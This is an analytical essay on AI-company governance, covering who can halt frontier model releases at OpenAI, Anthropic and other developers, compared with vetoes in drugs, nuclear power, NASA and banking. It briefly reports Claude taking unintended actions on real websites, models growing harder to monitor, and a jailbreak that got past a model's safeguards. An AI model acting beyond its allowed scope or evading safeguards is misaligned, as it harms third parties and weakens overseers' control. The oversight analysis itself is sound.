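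The dismissals involve people who would supply the evidence for stopping a release. Korbak investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A committee of part-time directors depends on findings like theirs, and on staff who feel able to pass on bad news. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". The interviews with ethics staff at other companies suggest that such uncertainty can silence people even if no one else is dismissed.

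The dismissed employees who wrote the letter have an obvious interest in describing their dismissal as a danger to safety, and they do not say how many colleagues have stopped raising concerns. Their requests are practical, though. They want OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside organisations, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have.

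OpenAI soon acted on that promise. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models and safeguards from within the company. The letter had raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but the company did not. Outside assessors can't be passed over for promotion at OpenAI, which should make it easier for them to report bad news. But they still depend on the company for access, and their right to assess a model does not include the right to stop its release.

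### Reviews at each stage and a faster stop

Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now controls a model from training to release. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally the public gets it. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release.

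The review before employees start using a model is the more important change, because less money and fewer promises depend on the decision at that point than in the last weeks before a launch. OpenAI had moved in the same direction for training in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continued any major reinforcement learning run. The paper described full safety cases as still an aspiration. Under such a rule, the people who want to continue a run would have to show that doing so is safe.

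In the new reviews, the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The group can only make recommendations about releasing a model, but it has more power over the disclosure of safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, and if people disagree about whether to do so, the advisory group decides.

OpenAI has also made it easier to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI therefore no longer has to rely on each research team to pass on the instruction. Such instructions can get lost. At Credit Suisse, an instruction to hold off never reached the trader who confirmed the extension of Archegos's swaps.

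But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, which took hours in September. The system also covers research, where a stop may last an afternoon, and it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to hold back a product that customers are expecting. If Control Room fails, model output stops until somebody restores it, whereas an objection from the Safety Advisory Group doesn't stop a launch by default.

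## Stop powers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

At five other large AI developers, senior executives usually decide whether to release a dangerous model, and safety staff advise them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes all five among the twelve developers with published safety policies. Anthropic goes furthest towards giving someone other than the chief executive a formal say. But no known case at any of the five resembles the two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested.

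The entries below for Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe the rules those companies published in 2025.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Safety lead's boss | Known delays and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; an outside trust elects most of its members | Not stated | A model withheld from the public and a training run delayed, both in 2026 |
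| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | A "corporate governance body" | Presumably Google's top executives | Unclear | A chatbot held back before 2023 |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Presumably the chief executive and board | Unclear | A Windows feature delayed in 2024 |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear | An AI assistant delayed in Europe in 2024 |
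| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably Elon Musk | Unclear | Limits on image editing in 2026, after release |

### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying models whenever its safeguards fell short. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this could mean temporarily pausing training.

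Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for a company whose rivals really would carry on and do worse, but each rival can make the same argument, which is how the firms in Bouvard and Lee's model all come to abandon risk management.

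Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. These are models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would probably double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

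Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of one careless rival. Neither promise then requires a delay, because the lead is too short for the first to apply and the rival's carelessness cancels the second. Yet this is when competitive pressure is strongest. The situation is close to normal for the industry, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

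Anthropic also judges for itself when a model is highly capable. Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The policy's test instead compares overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, but METR's estimate is close enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether the threshold is near.

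### Two signatures

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. The officer is a staff member who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes approving relevant releases.

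If both signatures are necessary, the officer has a formal veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both co-founded Anthropic. A co-founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to refuse the chief executive, but also has a large personal stake in the company's success. Landier and colleagues modelled this conflict of interest.

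The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway. The rule is well chosen, because competition is the excuse that a company under commercial pressure is most likely to use.

It has two weaknesses, though. First, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the argument about competitors was important enough to need the extra approval. Second, the approval may come after the launch, because Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each release and the reports cover models that are already public. The trustees could therefore refuse to approve a report about a model that customers have used for weeks. Sharma (2026), in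 *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure the approvals come first, and the policy doesn't settle this.

A candid Risk Report does not necessarily block a launch. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the whole industry's risk unacceptable, even if it decides to proceed.

The policy does more for people who object. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and reports about the officer go to a board member, among others. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. After the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, they must send it to the board and the Trust with the internal criticism. This rule is useful because objections can fail to reach senior people, as when Challenger's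 launch director never heard about the engineers' concerns. However, the board and the Trust receive the criticism only after the decision.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. The rest see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change still means fewer people could notice when a decision doesn't fit the evidence.

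### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is over the board. It generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board.

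The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block a launch themselves. They would have to persuade the directors the Trust elected, or replace them with people willing to overrule the chief executive. That would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for next week. The threat of replacing directors could still influence executives much earlier, but only if they think the trustees might carry it out.

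A critic quoted the 2023 announcement and argued that the Trust would not provide "a meaningful check" in practice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the Trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and it must keep them until the lawsuit ends.

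However, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. These powers help the Trust find out about a danger, but they don't require Anthropic to delay a launch in the meantime.

### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic has written rules about releases and has also limited some. In April 2026, it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. On 9 November, it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

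A good business enabler would recommend much the same thing, since customers got a product and the most dangerous abilities went to a smaller group. But, as with Google's App Engine, the outcome doesn't show whether the safety staff would have prevailed if they had thought the safeguards inadequate.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The suspension was a real restriction on Anthropic's research, since tests without the internet may be less realistic, but it didn't block a release and came after the unintended actions.

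The clearest voluntary stop came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). News reports differed about what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News reported that pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had been delayed from November to January. This second account is better supported because *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported it.

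A six-week delay is a substantial concession if rivals are only about three months behind, since it could use up half of the lead. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Neither of the policy's two promises seems to have required the delay. Anthropic instead used its freedom to pause whenever it saw fit, which it had clarified in April 2026.

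The chief executive therefore appears to have made the decision, or at least supported it. Like OpenAI's pauses in the summer, the delay doesn't show what would happen if the safety staff wanted to stop and he didn't.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. People who know how a model was built may be very good at finding its weaknesses, but some may hope to return to their old teams, which could make them more lenient.

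### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic presents safety as good for business more openly than most companies. In 2023, it assured customers in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the new policy would not disrupt its products, and compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim of showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and of getting AI companies to compete on safety.

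In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one mechanism behind what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

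This broader version of the case for business enablers has the same limit. Recruits and customers can reward only practices they can see, such as a published policy or an announced delay, so they can't reward a reviewer for blocking a product they never heard about. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, visible safety work would get more attention than refusals that outsiders never see.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the November delay, which suggests that investors liked it or at least didn't mind it. But Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so traders may have been reacting to those instead. If the delay did please investors, it was a weak test of whether Anthropic would stop when doing so would lower its share price.

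As a harder test, Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and staff pay, because a company that can't afford to stop has already decided not to. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion, so it could survive a delay. But it also had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, which it would still have to pay if it paused training.

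Critics mostly argue that Anthropic's caution is real but too small. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But the November delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down on its own for six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

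Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. That is still useful if reviewers can finish in two weeks, but it would be better evidence of a stop power if someone could extend the wait over the research teams' objections. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

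### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out how the lab handles severe risks from its most capable models. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must prepare a safety case. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an appropriate corporate governance body must approve the case before the model becomes generally available. On paper, this is a strong default because the launch can't go ahead without approval.

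The weak point is who the governance body is. An earlier version of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave three examples: two councils within the laboratory, one for responsibility and safety and one for artificial general intelligence, and a compliance council at Google. All three are internal, and Google can change their members. An analysis of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises its tougher security standard but calls the new governance section "thin" and notes how much still depends on the company's own judgement.

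Two older episodes suggest how much the power to block a launch can change in practice while a company's principles stay the same. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that, before OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, Google executives had repeatedly turned down engineers who wanted to release a chatbot, because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

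Google then hurried to launch its own chatbot, Bard. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled members of her own team who judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, and that they approved a limited, experimental launch.

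If Bloomberg's sources were right, the override began inside the safety team. It could be absent from a count of disputes between safety staff and executives, because the executives received an assessment from the head of the team and may never have had to reject one. The evidence comes largely from employees, many of them unnamed. An experimental launch was also a reasonable compromise if the risks were modest. But the two episodes fit Bouvard and Lee's account of competition.

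### Microsoft and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board had approved it later.

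Nobody had asked the board, so there was no decision to overrule. The same thing happened at the company where a security chief discovered a human resources application only after it went live. If the board approves a launch afterwards, a list of its decisions would show an approval and no dispute. A technical barrier might have worked better than a rule. For example, engineers could have needed a code that only the board could issue to connect the model to a public product.

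Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff assess a model and its safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it, and executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not adequately reduce. The executives therefore judge whether a risk requires a pause, as OpenAI's chief executive does.

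Microsoft's best-known delay had little to do with that framework. In June 2024, days before the planned launch, the company postponed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved screenshots. Outside security researchers had shown that an intruder could easily read the stored information. Microsoft strengthened the protections and released Recall widely in April 2025. Its own security staff may have objected earlier, but the company postponed the launch only after the criticism was public.

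### Meta's automated reviews

For several years, human reviewers at Meta assessed the privacy and social risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a feature generally could not launch without their approval. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

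Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. The documents NPR saw, however, showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

This change is closer to removing a veto than anything in the interviews with security chiefs. Products still had to pass a review before release, but for most of them no person could refuse approval at that stage anymore. Automation has some advantages, since software applies the same rules regardless of deadlines or career concerns. Automating the review of trivial changes also gives human reviewers more time for dangerous ones.

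But the product team supplies the answers. If the team misses or understates a risk, the software has little other information to base its decision on. The arrangement would be much safer if human reviewers checked a random sample of the automated decisions and could halt a launch when the answers were wrong.

NPR also reported that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products in the European Union. European regulators had already shown they could delay a launch. In June 2024, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish privacy regulator asked it not to train its models on European users' posts. The assistant launched there in March 2025.

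In February 2025, Meta published a separate Frontier AI Framework for its most capable models. The framework committed Meta to withholding a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk, and to stopping development of a critical-risk model. A leadership team made the decision after reviewing the assessment. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a similar model from a competitor could weaken the case for stopping, much as it can under Anthropic's current policy.

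### xAI's thresholds

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It set numerical conditions for releasing its Grok models. A model was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

A numerical limit has an advantage over a committee that executives can ignore, because nobody has to win an argument to block a launch. It works only if the limit is strict and somebody enforces it. A limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time will block few launches. xAI also said it intended to designate "risk owners", but did not say who would refuse a release if a model failed a test.

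xAI's conduct gives little sign that anyone there can effectively block a launch. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. In January 2026, after regulators in several countries had begun to act, xAI restricted Grok's image editing because people had used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

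In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. Another said that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he associated safety with censorship. Both were anonymous and had left the company, so their accounts may be one-sided. The timing of the Grok 4 launch is public, though, and a safety team with an effective veto would probably have delayed it at least briefly.

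### Published rules and unpublished refusals

The public record is biased towards stops that executives support. A chief executive who decides to delay a model can announce it in an essay, but has no reason to disclose overruling a safety officer. Chief executives may not want to publicise a refusal that stood either, because it would reveal that the company had built something its own staff thought too dangerous. The delays to Recall and to Meta's assistant are publicly known partly because the objections came from outsiders.

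Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring the missing information. If the company starts using an important new model internally between Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right choices. Neither rule requires the company to disclose an objection by the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive's response.

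The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to find out whether safety teams can still block launches. Someone with an employee's access could count how often a safety team's first recommendation differed from the terms on which the model was released. The evaluators could publish that count without revealing anything secret about the model, but they would need the companies' permission.

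## Rules and structures that give a function the power to stop

At the AI companies, executives can mostly rewrite the rules that would let someone refuse a launch. Executives in some older industries have less of that freedom. A European drug company can't lawfully sell a batch of tablets until a qualified professional has certified it, and the chief executive can't sign instead. The rules for nuclear plants, spacecraft and banks are weaker, and their failures help show what a working veto needs.

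### Drugs: a refusal with legal force

American drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* also requires the company to put the unit's duties in writing and follow them. Under a related rule, the unit must approve a batch's production records before the company releases the batch. Selling a drug made in breach of these rules is illegal even if the drug itself is fine, so a manager who overrides the unit risks breaking the law as well as harming patients.

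In 2021, a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with material from another vaccine. Johnson & Johnson said that quality checks caught the batch before anyone put it into vials. News reports put the loss at up to 15 million doses, at a time when demand was very high. The check worked, but this was an easy case because nobody is known to have argued for using the batch.

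A company can also bypass the quality unit. FDAnews reported that inspectors found a manufacturer whose written procedures left out the unit's power to reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream and approved its manufacturing and quality records. The unit's legal veto didn't prevent this, but it did make the bypass a violation that an inspector could find.

The European system gives the veto to an individual. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a "qualified person" to certify each batch in a register, which stays open to inspectors for at least five years. A company can't get a manufacturing licence without the services of at least one qualified person. The national regulator must register or approve that person, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*,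 and countries may suspend one who faces disciplinary proceedings. Signing a bad batch can therefore end a career, which gives the signer a strong reason to resist pressure from an employer.

Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a finished batch awaiting certification for release stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. Separate storage, labels or a tested computer system keeps it out of saleable stock. The qualified person makes sure that someone has checked the test results, suppliers, audits and open investigations. They may delegate much of this checking but not the certification. The site can move the batch into saleable stock only after receiving a formal, unambiguous notice of certification. If that notice is lost, the batch stays where it is, whereas a lost message at Credit Suisse let Archegos's swaps go through.

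The qualified person has discretion to certify a batch despite an unexpected event during manufacturing, provided that the batch meets its registered specifications, the company has investigated thoroughly, and the effect on quality and safety is negligible. The factory therefore has good reason to report a problem early and help the qualified person understand it.

The drug model also has weaknesses. Qualified persons usually work for the company or under contract to it, and nothing in these rules stops the company from replacing an awkward one. They also depend on records that other people prepare. Most importantly, they decide whether a batch matches a standard that regulators have already approved, after somebody else has decided whether the medicine is worth its risks. An AI safety reviewer seldom has such a standard. The model would transfer best to dangers a company can test for in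 advance, and badly to disputes about how people might misuse a new product.

### Nuclear plants: independence without a clear veto

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear companies to give quality staff enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and check that they are carried out. This includes "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", according to the regulation's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Quality staff must also have direct access to the managers they need to reach. Other sections of the regulation require companies to prevent the installation of faulty parts, but this passage doesn't expressly let quality staff halt a project.

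That independence can mean little in practice. Inspectors at the Zimmer plant in Ohio had it on paper, but the regulator had to stop the work. The rule had been in force for about a decade when the NRC investigated the plant's construction in 1981 and found false quality records and harassment of quality inspectors. The NRC proposed a fine of $200,000 and, in November 1982, halted all safety-related construction. The owners later converted the nearly finished plant to burn coal.

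The rule may soon become optional. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed 17 changes, one of which, it says, would let companies choose a new, internationally aligned quality assurance standard. At companies that chose it, quality staff would keep their current level of protection from cost and schedule pressure only to the extent that the new standard provides it.

### NASA: objections on the record

After the Columbia accident, NASA separated the people who manage a programme's budget and schedule from those who hold technical authority over it. Engineering, safety and medical staff now have their own lines of command up to headquarters, and NASA funds the holders of technical authority independently of the programme. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which can go up level by level to the head of the agency.

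NASA soon tested these arrangements. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose from part of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the certificate of flight readiness but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

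Scolese and O'Connor had no effective veto, but Griffin heard their objections and had to publicly defend his decision to launch. Challenger's launch director never heard the engineers' objections. Griffin argued that waiting would create more schedule pressure later, since NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. The safe return doesn't prove him right, because most flights with damaged seals before Challenger also returned safely.

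The same system also led managers to postpone a launch in February 2009. A fuel valve had broken on an earlier flight, and a long review had not produced enough confidence that Discovery was safe to fly. The shuttle flew in March after more tests and analysis. The system is better at making senior people face an objection than at overruling them.

### Banks: a compulsory officer with an optional veto

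The Federal Reserve requires large American banks to have a chief risk officer, whose pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of risk. The rule does not give the officer a right to refuse a deal.

Large national banks must also meet standards set in 2014 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another regulator. These require the board or its risk committee to approve the hiring, removal and pay of the bank's top risk executives, and bar executives of front-line businesses from overseeing those risk executives. In December 2025, the regulator proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. That would exempt most of the banks now covered but leave in place the separate requirement for a chief risk officer.

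Banking Dive reports that people once saw the chief risk officer as having veto authority, but that banks have reconsidered. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former chief risk officer, said that the officer "should lead by influence, not by authority". This is about as close as any industry has come to openly recasting gatekeepers as enablers. Holmquist said he had built up enough credibility that when he told managers a plan didn't fit the bank's strategy, they would reply that they had been thinking the same. His example is less encouraging than he intends, because it doesn't cover cases where managers disagreed with him.

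Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The vacancy may not have caused the failure, because the bank had already made many of the investments that sank it. But the bank could carry on all its daily business while the post was empty, whereas a European drug factory without a qualified person would have had to stop releasing batches immediately.

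A simple written rule can help protect a chief risk officer from a hostile chief executive. James Lam, who chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he had sought a rule barring the chief executive from hiring or firing the chief risk officer, or changing the officer's pay, without the committee's approval.

European rules give stronger protection against dismissal but make a veto optional. EU law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. Under the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines, the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions, and the grounds for any objection should be documented. A bank that also grants a veto over decisions made below board level should, according to the guidelines, specify what the veto covers, how the business can appeal and when the board becomes involved. An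 AI company could adopt this wording with few changes.

### Six features, with a case for and against each

These industries suggest six features that make a refusal harder to override. For each feature, the table lists one case that had it and one that lacked it.

| Feature | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch waits by default | European drug batches stay in quarantine until certification | OpenAI's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's opinion |
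| An override needs a named person and a written reason | NASA's administrator overrode two recorded objections in 2006 | One manager quietly waived a launch constraint for six shuttle flights |
| Pay, budget and dismissal are outside the product line | NASA funds technical authority separately from its programmes | Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme's resources before the Columbia accident |
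| Information arrives early | Bank E's credit officer learned how bankers thought before approving their deals | Important officials didn't know that Boeing had made the 737 MAX software more powerful |
| The reviewer can go straight to the board or regulator | Goethebank's risk staff warned the board, which acted too late | NASA managers told Thiokol's representative that the launch was not his concern |
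| Someone has the technical means to halt | OpenAI can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a decision | Credit Suisse's back office had already booked the swaps that a trader was told to hold |

The default looks the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on anyone being brave at the right moment. But it does little if the rules make it easy to override, as the shuttle's waived launch constraint showed.

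Direct access to the board is the weakest feature by itself, since the board may do nothing. A technical switch doesn't help until someone decides to use it. Independence from the product line can do harm if it cuts reviewers off from the people who know the product, so reviewers probably also need a right to inspect records and run tests. None of these comparisons is a controlled test, and the industries differ in many other ways.

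### AI rules that support the internal team

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow its safety chapter divide responsibility for severe risks much as they would under the three lines model. The board oversees the risks, and executives in charge of activities such as research and products are responsible for managing them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not run the business activities that create the risks. Internal auditors or outside assessors provide assurance.

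The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns. This would help an internal team stay independent and get the information it needs, but it doesn't give the team a veto. The company must decide that the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, but it may leave that decision to the executives who want to launch.

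California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. A safety officer can therefore warn executives that a hurried launch would break a commitment the state can enforce, but has fewer grounds for that warning if the framework commits the company to little.

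The law's whistleblower protections may matter more. They cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks, and forbid retaliation if those employees report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and brief senior officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

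This usefully reverses the burden of proof, but it covers disclosures to only a short list of recipients, which generally excludes journalists and independent evaluators. A safety researcher who considers talking to an outside evaluator part of the job could still lose that job over how they did it.

Regulators also need to learn about incidents, and the rules on reporting them are unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

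### When the government stops a model

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive called on 10 June 2026 for the US government to have legal power to block dangerous AI releases. The government acted against Anthropic two days later.

Amazon told officials about a jailbreak that could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and expose the model's skill at cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Anthropic got 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model. The government imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline entirely.

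The order was very effective as a stop, but it had few of the other features of a good veto. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch* that the government issued it without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was more dangerous than other models. The officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed. An internal safety team could learn very little from this about which launches the government would stop next.

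Developers can already volunteer their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body whose $15 million budget Sexton considers far too small. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, private auditors licensed by the government would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before each launch whether to block the model, so launches would still go ahead by default.

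The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar flaw in a framework built on compulsory testing by CAISI. The testers can't block a release, and if they miss a deadline, the developer may launch anyway. A company would then benefit whenever the testers were short of staff. Making developers wait until testing is finished would remove that benefit, but a slow agency could then delay harmless models for months.

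Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, doubts that the launch is the right moment for the main check. She told Axios that companies' commercial incentives would create pressure to rush any test before release, and suggested examining each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also cover models that only staff use. A product with a new and specific danger would still need a release gate, because it could appear the day after a quarterly check.

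### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: company risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a waiting period before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and measures to slow development at the frontier. The law would let the government block public releases and internal training or use. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers a government veto to trusting the companies.

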